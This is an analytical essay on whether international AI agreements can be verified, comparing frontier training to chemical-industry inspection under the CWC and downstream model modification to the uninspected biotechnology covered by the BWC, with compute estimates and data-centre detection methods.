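# Verifying AI agreements: frontier training as chemistry-like, downstream model modification as biology-like

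## The argument and the terms it uses

Most states belong to both the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), each of which bans a whole class of weapon. The CWC has a standing inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member states declare their chemical activities to it every year, and it sends teams to check a selection of the declared sites. The BWC has no standing verification system.

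In Britain, the chemical rules also cover production that looks nothing like weapons-making. A site can be inspected if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary carbon-based chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 66 organisations that declared such production in 2025. The OPCW made five routine inspections in the country that year, three of them at these sites. At one of the three, inspectors used sampling and analysis, a laboratory check on whether a site's work matches its declaration.

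Inspectors make no such visits to biotechnology laboratories. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) gives the usual example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The building around it may also hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. States have broken the BWC, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the violations notorious. In August 2026 the convention's members were still negotiating over compliance and verification, with five negotiating days left to finish a report four years in the making, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

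Anyone designing an international agreement on AI has to ask which of these two treaties the technology would allow. Daley works through one possible agreement, in which the United States and China declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation and carry out no undeclared ones. Such a deal is of little use to either side without verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The parties can declare, count and inspect data centres if these are like chemical plants, but if they are like fermenters, the parties would have to rely more on each other's promises.

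According to the two-phase argument, states can verify the training of the most capable models much as they verify the chemical industry, but later work on a model is hard to verify, as biotechnology is. On this view, agreements must therefore rest on training.

### How developers make and change a model

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

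Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict a vast body of data, much of it text from the internet.

Post-training means all training after pre-training, whether the original developer or someone else does it. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data, for instance to make a general model better at one specialised job. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

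Inference is running a trained model to answer a question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Deployment is inference in actual use, whether by customers, soldiers or anyone else.

The two-phase argument separates frontier training from downstream modification. Frontier training is pretraining together with the large post-training runs that produce the most capable models of the day. Downstream modification means changing an existing model or deriving a new one from it, chiefly by fine-tuning or distillation, and the argument groups deployment with it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers how governments might use control of computing hardware, instead divides a model's life into development and deployment, and counts fine-tuning as an "enhancement" within development. Most fine-tuning is therefore grouped with development in that paper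 but with deployment in the two-phase argument. Under the two-phase argument, a post-training run can belong to either phase depending on its size and purpose, which makes it awkward to write a treaty definition.

### How many chips a job needs

The unit for counting training is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The number of chips that a job needs follows from four quantities:

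N = C / (p × u × t)

Here C is the total number of FLOP in the job, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u is the share of that peak speed the job achieves, and t is the time available in seconds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, rearranges the same relation to calculate C from a developer's records of its chips. It gives a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, when working with 16-bit numbers. It also reports that training runs for language models achieve between 20% and 60% of peak speed, and that the large ones last two to four months.

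Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, is a good test of the formula because Meta published details that most developers don't. Pretraining took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Assuming 40% utilisation and 90 days of training (7.8 million seconds), the formula gives roughly 12,200 chips, while Meta used 16,384. Across the full range of utilisation and duration that Erben and colleagues report, the estimate varies from about 6,000 to 37,000 chips, so the formula is better for estimating the rough size of an installation than its exact chip count.

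Erben and colleagues also estimate that Meta used 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the pretraining figure, for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. Doing this over the same 90 days at the same utilisation would take about 110 chips. And this was the developer's own fine-tuning of a very large model, rather than a modest adjustment by an outsider.

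An inspector can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate the most compute a site could supply. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, a building with 1,000 H100s can complete about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is a little under half of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The Act's figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

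The ceiling is somewhat flexible. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which would bring the same building almost to the European threshold, so an agreement that counts chips has to specify which number formats it assumes. A cheat could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Spread over a full year, the Llama run would need only about 3,000 chips, though Erben and colleagues report a general belief that training runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year. C also falls as training methods improve.

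### The five premises

Written out in steps, the two-phase argument runs as follows.

1. Activity that is large, concentrated and distinctive can be verified; activity that is small, widespread and generic cannot.
2. Frontier training is large, concentrated and distinctive.
3. Downstream modification and deployment are small, widespread and generic.
4. Dangerous capability comes from frontier training and cannot be had from downstream work alone.
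5. So verification must rest on training.

This section reconstructs the argument from parts found across the literature on arms control and on AI computing power. Writers who accept one part do not always accept the others.

The general rule about what can be verified (premise 1) comes from the study of arms control, where two properties of a technology matter most. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell prohibited or military use from permitted or civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and so how much else an inspection would reveal. Daley contrasts fixed ballistic missiles, whose silos are large and look like little else, with biotechnology, which is used throughout legitimate industry and where outsiders can't easily tell what it is being used for.

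Daley then places frontier compute "uneasily between the cases". A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. This gives qualified support to the claim that frontier training is distinctive (premise 2). It better supports the claim that frontier training is large and concentrated. Barnett agrees on that point, noting that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. The mixture of uses also makes a chemical plant a better model for a data centre than a missile silo, because chemical plants are inspected even though nearly everything that happens in them is lawful.

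Barnett holds that training is much easier to restrain than inference. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but will then run on a single cluster of a few chips. Scher and Thiergart also say that inference is difficult to monitor, because the monitor would have to know about every copy of the model. Distillation can be done at an even smaller scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art models.

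Premise 3 treats downstream modification and deployment as one category, but they differ in scale. One person's use of a model takes very little computing, while a service for hundreds of millions of people is an industrial operation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that most AI computing already goes to inference, and that inference at scale needs centralised data centres just as large-scale training does.

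### The premise that usually goes unstated

The argument depends most on premise 4, the claim that dangerous capability comes only from frontier training, but writers seldom state it explicitly. Without it, the first three premises establish only where inspectors could see, not that the danger arises there. A state could open every large training run to inspection, keep every promise about those runs, and still acquire a dangerous capability by modifying an existing model.

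Barnett comes closest to stating the argument openly, giving two conditions for an effective training threshold. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models that developers can train below the threshold must remain non-dangerous. Other works supply parts of the argument. Erben and colleagues describe sufficient pretraining as a "necessary foundation" on which capabilities can emerge once a developer applies the right post-training. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) uses the same order in its definitions, which treat a base model as the starting point for all later adaptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher model, and so cannot directly advance the state of the art.

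All of this supports a weak reading of the premise, that someone must carry out a frontier training run before a dangerous capability can exist. An agreement that covers only training depends on a stronger reading, that a model acceptable at the end of training stays acceptable however people modify it afterwards. For example, a developer might declare its training run, pass every inspection and release the model's weights. Someone could then download the weights and use a hundred chips to fine-tune the model until it gives competent help with a weapon. The weak reading would still hold, because the capability traces back to a frontier run, but the agreement would have failed.

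Barnett's definitions offer a way around this difficulty. They count a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, if it could substantially help to develop a system that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. A rule against training such models covers the hundred-chip case in advance. However, regulators must then judge, before a training run begins, everything that other people might later make from the model, and Barnett concedes that nobody can currently tell before training what capabilities a system will have. Whether the strong reading of premise 4 holds is an empirical question that depends on how much capability fine-tuning and distillation can add to a model and how much they merely bring out.

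The conclusion that verification must rest on training (premise 5) also goes further than most of its supporters do. Daley calls training compute "defensible as a near-term verification object" because a large run is a reasonably visible industrial event and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But Daley denies that it is a permanent proxy for capability, since some models now gain new abilities from longer computation at inference, with no new training run to declare. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a pretraining run as a proxy for risk and add that future agreements may have to cover inference or post-training. Barnett proposes prohibiting training above a threshold while letting people run existing models, because Barnett judges that none of those is catastrophically dangerous yet.

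## Why chemical industry is inspected and biotechnology is not

Under Premise 1, verification depends on size, concentration and distinctiveness. The two-phase argument uses the chemical industry as its model of verifiable activity. That industry is large, but it has thousands of plants across most of the world, it supplies almost every other industry, and much of its equipment can make many different products. Concentration and a distinctive appearance therefore cannot explain why it is open to inspection, and we need to know what does before we can draw conclusions about AI from the comparison.

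### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give the most systematic answer. They start from a trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman set out in 2020. An arms control agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it exposes the inspected state's weaknesses to a rival. An inequality captures the condition. Let D be the least access that would expose a violation, and S the most access that a state can give without endangering its security or its industry. States can then verify an agreement only if

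D ≤ S

Low distinguishability raises D, on the left side, because inspectors have to look more closely when banned and permitted activities look alike. Integration affects S, on the right side. If a technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, an inspector checking one use will also see much else, so S falls.

Vaynman and Volpe judge a technology's distinguishability by its physical characteristics, how a state develops it, how the state deploys it, and how quickly the state could convert civilian versions to military use. Warships between the world wars scored high because they had large guns, heavy armour and their own methods of construction. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore left monitoring to each country's intelligence services. Nuclear material scores low on all four attributes, since the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb.

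Vaynman and Volpe describe integration by two attributes adapted from economic research on general-purpose technologies. These are the range of a technology's uses and its marginal cost, which matters because cheap technologies spread. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones might find weak points in other military drones, or learn how a firm builds a valuable power system. An inspector visiting a nuclear reactor would learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, and assume that governments care most about military secrets and almost as much about economic ones.

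The two properties combine into four zones.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Permissive zone: few obstacles to an agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Detection constraint: agreement possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) |
| **Wide use** | Disclosure constraint: states watch from outside or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) | Dead zone: inspectors need close access and states refuse it (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

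To test this, Vaynman and Volpe assembled 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some, including rockets and satellites, changed zone over time, so there are 29 episodes in total. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory and five are neutral, usually because something other than technology decided the outcome. The remaining episode, biotechnology since 1953, gives only "moderate" support.

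The data set leaves out technologies that are not weapons in themselves, but Vaynman and Volpe give quick scores to a few of them in the paper's online appendix, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. They rate both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the combination that defines the dead zone. They put little weight on such cases because states have had few reasons to limit these technologies.

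### Identical scores, opposite outcomes

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology from 1850 to 2020 and biotechnology from 1953 to 2020 the same scores. They rate both as having military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and as narrow in military use but widespread in civilian use. Yet they place chemistry with nuclear technology in the zone where intrusive inspection can work, and biotechnology with cyber weapons in the "dead zone".

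Vaynman and Volpe argue in the appendix that when military and civilian integration differ, the outcome depends on whether military or civilian concerns weigh more in the negotiations. In the chemical case, armed forces saw benefits in inspection and few risks. Companies wanted to avoid intrusive visits, but domestic authorities in many countries already inspected them, and by the 1990s their technology was mature and held few secrets worth stealing. Governments persuaded them to accept inspection. Biotechnology companies, by contrast, were making a series of discoveries that they guarded closely, and they strongly opposed inspection.

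This is a plausible account of the two negotiations but a weak test of the theory. If governments put military secrets first, as Vaynman and Volpe generally assume, both technologies belong in the zone where inspection can work. They move biotechnology out of that zone only after looking at how the bargaining went, so the classification depends partly on the outcome it is supposed to predict. An analyst in 1985 with only the scores could not have predicted which treaty would include inspectors. Similarly, knowing that AI is widespread in civilian life and that its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish is not enough to predict whether it will be inspected, like the chemical industry, or not, like biotechnology.

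The dates also fit poorly with the idea that civilian integration kept verification out of the BWC. Negotiators worked out the convention between 1968 and 1971. Vaynman and Volpe date the start of biology's high integration to 1953, when the structure of DNA was discovered, but they also write that genetic engineering, which became practical in 1973, was what mattered for civilian use. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. So states agreed to a convention without verification before there was much of a modern biotechnology industry to protect. The appendix does mention that the drafters saw biology spreading through science and commerce. Even so, civilian integration explains the failure of later attempts to add verification much better than it explains the original omission.

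A two-level score also hides differences of degree. The appendix describes biotechnology's distinguishability as "extremely low" and chemical technology's as "quite low", but the data set records both as low. The difference hardly matters when observing from outside the plant but matters a lot when inspecting inside it, as the OPCW's methods show.

### How the OPCW checks chemical industry

The CWC bans toxic chemicals only when they are held for use as weapons, so a waterworks can legally keep chlorine. Because no inspectorate could check intentions across a whole industry, the treaty's Annex on Chemicals sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by their usefulness for weapons and for peaceful purposes. The Verification Annex sets the rules for declarations and inspections. The threshold above which a state must declare a chemical is lower for the more dangerous schedules.

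| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest precursors, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin | 100 grams at a research, medical or pharmaceutical site |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with moderate commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
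| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Most of the industry's ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each state to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Its category of "other chemical production facilities" covers much of the industry, but excludes plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. A lower declaration threshold applies to chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Many warfare agents contain these elements, so a plant that handles them has more of the relevant equipment and skill.

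The process begins with the yearly declarations required by Article VI of the treaty, which the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes. Some declarations cover planned activity. Under the timetable set out by Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the government declares planned Schedule 1 activity at least 90 days before the year begins, and planned Schedule 2 and 3 activity at least 60 days before. For ordinary organic chemicals, it declares only the past year's activity, within 90 days of the year's end.

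The OPCW then picks declared sites for routine inspection. A Schedule 2 plant becomes eligible at ten times the amount that triggers a declaration, and a Schedule 3 site at 200 tonnes. Schedule 2 sites normally get at least 48 hours' notice. Schedule 3 sites and ordinary chemical plants get 120 hours, and their inspections normally last no more than a day. The team compares the site with its declaration and looks for signs of undeclared scheduled chemicals, especially those on Schedule 1. If it takes samples, it can set its instruments to report only matches with a library of relevant compounds, so the inspectors can check for a nerve agent without learning the company's own recipe.

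Before the pandemic the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year, most of them at plants making ordinary organic chemicals. For 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 a year, in an industry with thousands of plants. In 2025 inspectors made three visits among Britain's 66 declaring organisations, and at that rate they would need 22 years to reach each one once. Routine inspection therefore deters by sampling. A company that misdeclares its production will probably get away with it in any one year, but it can't count on that, and it has to keep records that would pass an inspection.

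To reach undeclared sites, any member may request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The host must let the team in but may manage its access, for instance by locking data away and covering equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe credit these limits with easing states' fears for their military secrets, and chemical companies' experience of domestic inspection helped negotiators protect commercial secrets. In the inequality, managed access raises S without raising D. States have practised challenge inspections in exercises, but none requested a real one in the treaty's first 25 years.

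CWC verification works well on industry that a cooperative state has declared, but much less well against a government determined to hide a programme, as Syria shows. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors, and gave them up for destruction under OPCW supervision. Inspectors then worked there for over a decade without getting a complete account of the programme. The government fell in December 2024, and the OPCW (2026) has since reported that more than 100 locations may have been part of the programme. Its staff had visited 20 of these since March 2025, taken 19 samples and collected roughly 6,000 documents. In January 2026 the new authorities handed over boxes holding more than 50,000 pages.

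### What the BWC has instead

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It sets no production thresholds. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or its ally may hold a veto.

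The convention relies largely on what states do at home and choose to report, rather than on inspection. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes a regime built from national oversight of laboratories, export controls, reporting and international cooperation. The reports members send each other, called confidence-building measures, are patchy enough that the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes letting struggling states submit them step by step. The same draft notes that voluntary transparency exercises are no substitute for verification.

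The negotiators deliberately left verification out of the treaty. According to Vaynman and Volpe, it would have required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union found unacceptable. The United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme, saw little military value in such weapons, and assumed that the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating. But after signing, the Soviet Union invested heavily in biological weapons and ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such compliance problems.

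After the Cold War, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add the verification it lacked. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to judge possible verification measures on scientific and technical grounds alone. In 1992 and 1993 VEREX examined 21 measures, including satellite imagery, declarations, interviews, audits, sampling and continuous on-site monitoring. It concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some combinations could strengthen confidence. A special conference in 1994 then created a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which spent six years drafting a legally binding protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks stopped.

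Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when members created the current Working Group, which decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes broad support for the draft among delegations and objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions. In August the United States also questioned wording about "legally-binding" arrangements, and India asked that any verification apply equally to all members.

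By the end of that month delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), including almost all the sub-paragraphs on what future verification discussions might cover. The draft only proposes another working group, open to every member, to discuss verification, and delegates had not settled whether the outcome could be legally binding. All agreement so far is provisional, since states may go back on individual paragraphs if the whole document fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The Working Group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report then goes to a review conference in 2027. Even if delegates agree on everything in December,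 the BWC will still have no inspectors for years.

### Physical and political explanations

Part of this difference comes from the technologies themselves. Chemical agents do not reproduce, so an army needs tonnes of them, and tonnes of precursors, to use them on a battlefield. Syria's stock of about 1,300 tonnes was small compared with those of the Cold War powers. A biological programme can keep a few vials in a freezer and grow a stock when it wants one. A declaration threshold based on weight therefore covers much of what matters in chemistry but very little in biology.

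On-site tests are also more conclusive in chemistry. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, odourless liquids, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, but a laboratory can tell them apart from a small sample. Hardly anybody has a peaceful reason to make sarin, so identifying it is almost enough to show that it was meant as a weapon. A culture of anthrax bacteria is much weaker evidence, since the laboratory that holds it may be making a vaccine, studying outbreaks in cattle or preparing a weapon. An inspector would have to work out which from quantities, records and the rest of the research programme. Defensive research is especially hard to judge, because scientists who want to protect soldiers against a pathogen have to study how it could harm them.

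The other physical explanations are weaker. Multi-purpose equipment is common in both industries, and Vaynman and Volpe find that both could convert quickly to weapons production. Quick conversion makes both hard to monitor, so it can't explain why only one has inspectors. Biological weapons production is slightly easier to conceal, because small-scale equipment suitable for it became available in the 1990s, while negotiators were working on the protocol.

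Better relations between the great powers at the end of the Cold War were probably necessary for the CWC's inspections, but they were not enough to bring inspection to biology. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection around 1970 and accepted it for chemical weapons in 1987, though chemistry had not changed much in between. If the BWC had come up for negotiation in 1987 instead of 1968, it might well have included some form of inspection. However, the protocol talks for the BWC took place after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and they still failed.

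Concern over trade secrets did more to defeat the protocol. Governments inspect biology too, so the usual contrast between a regulated chemical industry and a secretive biotechnology industry is only partly right. Smith and colleagues describe national inspectors comparing laboratories' inventories, access logs and equipment records, and regulators routinely visit drug manufacturers. Biotechnology companies could clearly accept inspection itself, but they objected to foreign inspectors seeing research that competitors would pay for. A mature chemical plant has fewer such secrets to lose, and the narrow sampling tests used there reveal fewer of them.

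Biodefence raised similar worries inside governments. An inspector who learns which pathogens a country can detect, and which vaccines it has, also learns where it is vulnerable. When the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it cited risks to national security and confidential business information, and doubted that the measures would catch cheats. By that assessment, the draft was in the dead zone, requiring too much access to be safe but too little to be effective.

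Export controls were another American objection in 2001, and they still hold up the talks. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological materials and equipment, while exporters want to keep the decision to themselves. CBW Events calls this probably the hardest issue before the Working Group, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as deeply contested. Chemical exports raise the same dispute. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has coordinated controls on both chemical and biological goods since 1985, and states still concluded the CWC. India borrowed language from the CWC when it drafted a compromise for the biological talks in August. Export disputes can delay a verification system, but the chemical case suggests that they don't prevent one.

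Iraq is a rare case of biological inspections imposed on a state. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required inspections that Iraq had little power to refuse. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. In 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted to having had an offensive biological programme. Skilled inspectors with broad access could therefore uncover such a programme, though slowly and against constant obstruction, and few states would volunteer for that kind of scrutiny.

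Inspectors need more access to verify biology than chemistry, mostly because of the physical differences between the two, but states grant less access for political reasons. Premise 1, that small, widespread and generic activity cannot be verified, is therefore too strong. It is more defensible to say that verifying such activity takes more access than states have so far been willing to grant one another.

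### Cases on the border

Some activities fall under both treaties or between them, and they are a good way to find out which features of chemistry matter.

Toxins are poisons that living things make. The BWC bans them as weapons, and the CWC covers them as toxic chemicals. Two of them, ricin from castor beans and saxitoxin from microscopic algae, are also on Schedule 1, so they come under OPCW declarations and inspections. This is possible because so few people have a legitimate use for the pure toxin that a limit of 100 grams burdens only a small number of laboratories. Members have made exceptions where lawful uses are more common. When the rules got in the way of ordinary medical work, members amended them so that a sender who ships up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes no longer has to give 30 days' notice. They also decided not to treat castor-oil mills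 as Schedule 1 plants, although the mills handle enormous quantities of beans that contain ricin.

Tonnage thresholds work less well for small multi-purpose chemical plants. These plants make batches of many different products, often for pharmaceutical or pesticide companies, and can switch between them at short notice. A plant that makes 29 tonnes a year of an unscheduled phosphorus compound, and no other organic chemicals, has nothing to declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Yet its equipment and staff may be better suited to making nerve agents than those of a huge plant that makes a single solvent. Tonnage measures how much a site produces, which is only loosely related to what it could produce. Terrorists need even smaller quantities than these plants make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin in the 1990s and released kilograms of it on the Tokyo subway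 in 1995. At this scale chemistry begins to look like biology, and the CWC relies on national laws, police work and the remote possibility of a challenge inspection.

The schedules can also be out of date. Novichok nerve agents were not on them in 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England. The CWC's general ban already covered the agents, but members had to change the schedules before the duties to declare them applied. They did so in 2019, adding chemicals to the schedules for the first time.

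Chemicals made by biological processes are the hardest to classify. For ordinary organic chemicals, the CWC's declaration rules cover production "by synthesis", and members have long disagreed about whether that includes fermentation. For example, one factory may make ethanol from petroleum-derived ethylene while another makes the same amount from maize, using yeast. If fermentation doesn't count as synthesis, only the first factory has to declare its production. If it does count, the rules would also cover distilleries and biofuel plants, adding a great many sites of little interest to inspectors. But excluding fermentation leaves out a growing share of the industry as manufacturers move more of their production to engineered microbes. The boundary between inspected chemistry and uninspected biology therefore depends partly on how the rules are worded, and it can shift as production methods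 change.

### What would make an AI activity chemistry-like

The comparison gives a list of features to look for in any AI activity that an agreement might cover.

| Feature | Chemistry-like | Biology-like |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum scale | A violation needs far more computing than most organisations have | A violation fits within computing that many organisations own |
| Regrowth | Closing or dismantling an installation removes the capability | Anyone who keeps a small sample or file can restore the capability |
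| Definition | Negotiators can write down a measurable amount or a list of banned items | Only purpose or context separates banned work from permitted work |
| Test on site | A narrow test shows whether the work matches its declaration | Inspectors have to study the whole research programme |
| Secrets | Operators can shield military and commercial secrets during the test | The test itself reveals the secrets |
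| Lawful users | Few, or already used to reporting to regulators | Many, changing often and unknown to regulators |

Inspection can work even if an activity is chemistry-like in only some rows. Bulk chemical production has very many lawful users, but a threshold in tonnes reduces the number to inspect to a manageable level. Ricin has no useful minimum scale, but the OPCW manages because almost nobody has a lawful need for it. Either large scale or rare lawful use can therefore be enough. When an activity has neither, such as growing common bacteria, inspectors have no practical way to choose where to look.

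The rows on testing and secrets are harder to leave out of the explanation. A chemical inspector can find out whether a plant made nerve agent without learning how it makes its best-selling product. Biology has no equally narrow test, which is a large part of why biotechnology companies and defence laboratories resisted inspection so firmly. In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the dead zone for a similar reason, because an inspector might have to see inside a system to learn what it was for. How much access an inspector needs depends on what the agreement bans. Checking how much computing a site used takes far less access than checking what the resulting model can do.

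The table omits concentration, although it is prominent in premise 1. Having few sites makes inspection cheaper and lets inspectors visit each of them more often. But the OPCW covers thousands of sites by requiring declarations from all of them and visiting a small number each year. An AI activity spread over thousands of data centres could still be chemistry-like if each centre had to declare its work and a short visit could catch a false declaration.

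## Whether frontier training can be seen and inspected

To catch a false declaration about frontier training, inspectors have to find the site, count its chips and determine what they are doing. Most of the support for Premise 2, that frontier training is large, concentrated and distinctive, concerns the first two tasks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for controlling AI through computing power because frontier AI requires it and outsiders can detect it in large amounts. According to the brief, the computing power needed for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade.

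### How big a frontier run is

The chip formula gives the size of what inspectors are looking for. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount above which an American executive order required developers to report their training between October 2023 and January 2025. Spread it over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on H100s working at 40% of their peak speed:

N = 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

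Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need about 20 megawatts (MW). *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that a whole AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use power. That brings the total to about 40 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, which would give 29 MW.

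By late 2026 a site of this size is small compared with the largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first. Its computing equipment draws 1,246 MW and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. The 10²⁶ run would occupy 2% of that site for 100 days, or all of it for about two days if the run could use every chip equally well. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that pace, the same 100-day run would occupy only 1% of the largest site by mid-2027.

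The largest training runs are also growing. In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. An inspector checking on the most capable models of the day is therefore looking for a very large run, while one enforcing a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP has to find a run that is a small fraction of the computing a large site does.

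### Finding the site

Outsiders can learn a great deal about a large data centre without entering it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on company announcements, news reports and other databases to find candidate sites, then on satellite images and permits to study them. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from visible cooling equipment or, when known, the number and type of chips. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

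A foreign government relying on public images alone would have had months of warning about Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2025. By September, satellite images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment, and several gas turbines stood across the state border in Mississippi. The site reached an estimated 946 MW in June 2026.

Estimates of how much AI computing outsiders have located are rising. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had identified sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (probably counted in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's unit for comparing chips). By September Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing across 86 sites. The rise suggests that the 15% figure was limited more by how many sites the researchers had examined than by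 how many they could detect.

Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Estimates for known Chinese sites also change. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered its estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. In a deal between the United States and China, public sources would therefore help Chinese inspectors more than American ones, though intelligence agencies presumably see more than Epoch AI does.

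Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection of data centres reliable above roughly 10 MW. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres, 3% have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin, because it comes mostly from one image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below.

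The 40 MW needed for a 10²⁶ run is well above that limit, although detection gets much harder as sites shrink. But the limit applies only if nobody is hiding anything. A state could generate its own electricity and keep the site off the utility's records. Even a visible load of this size is not proof of AI, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 29,000 chips.

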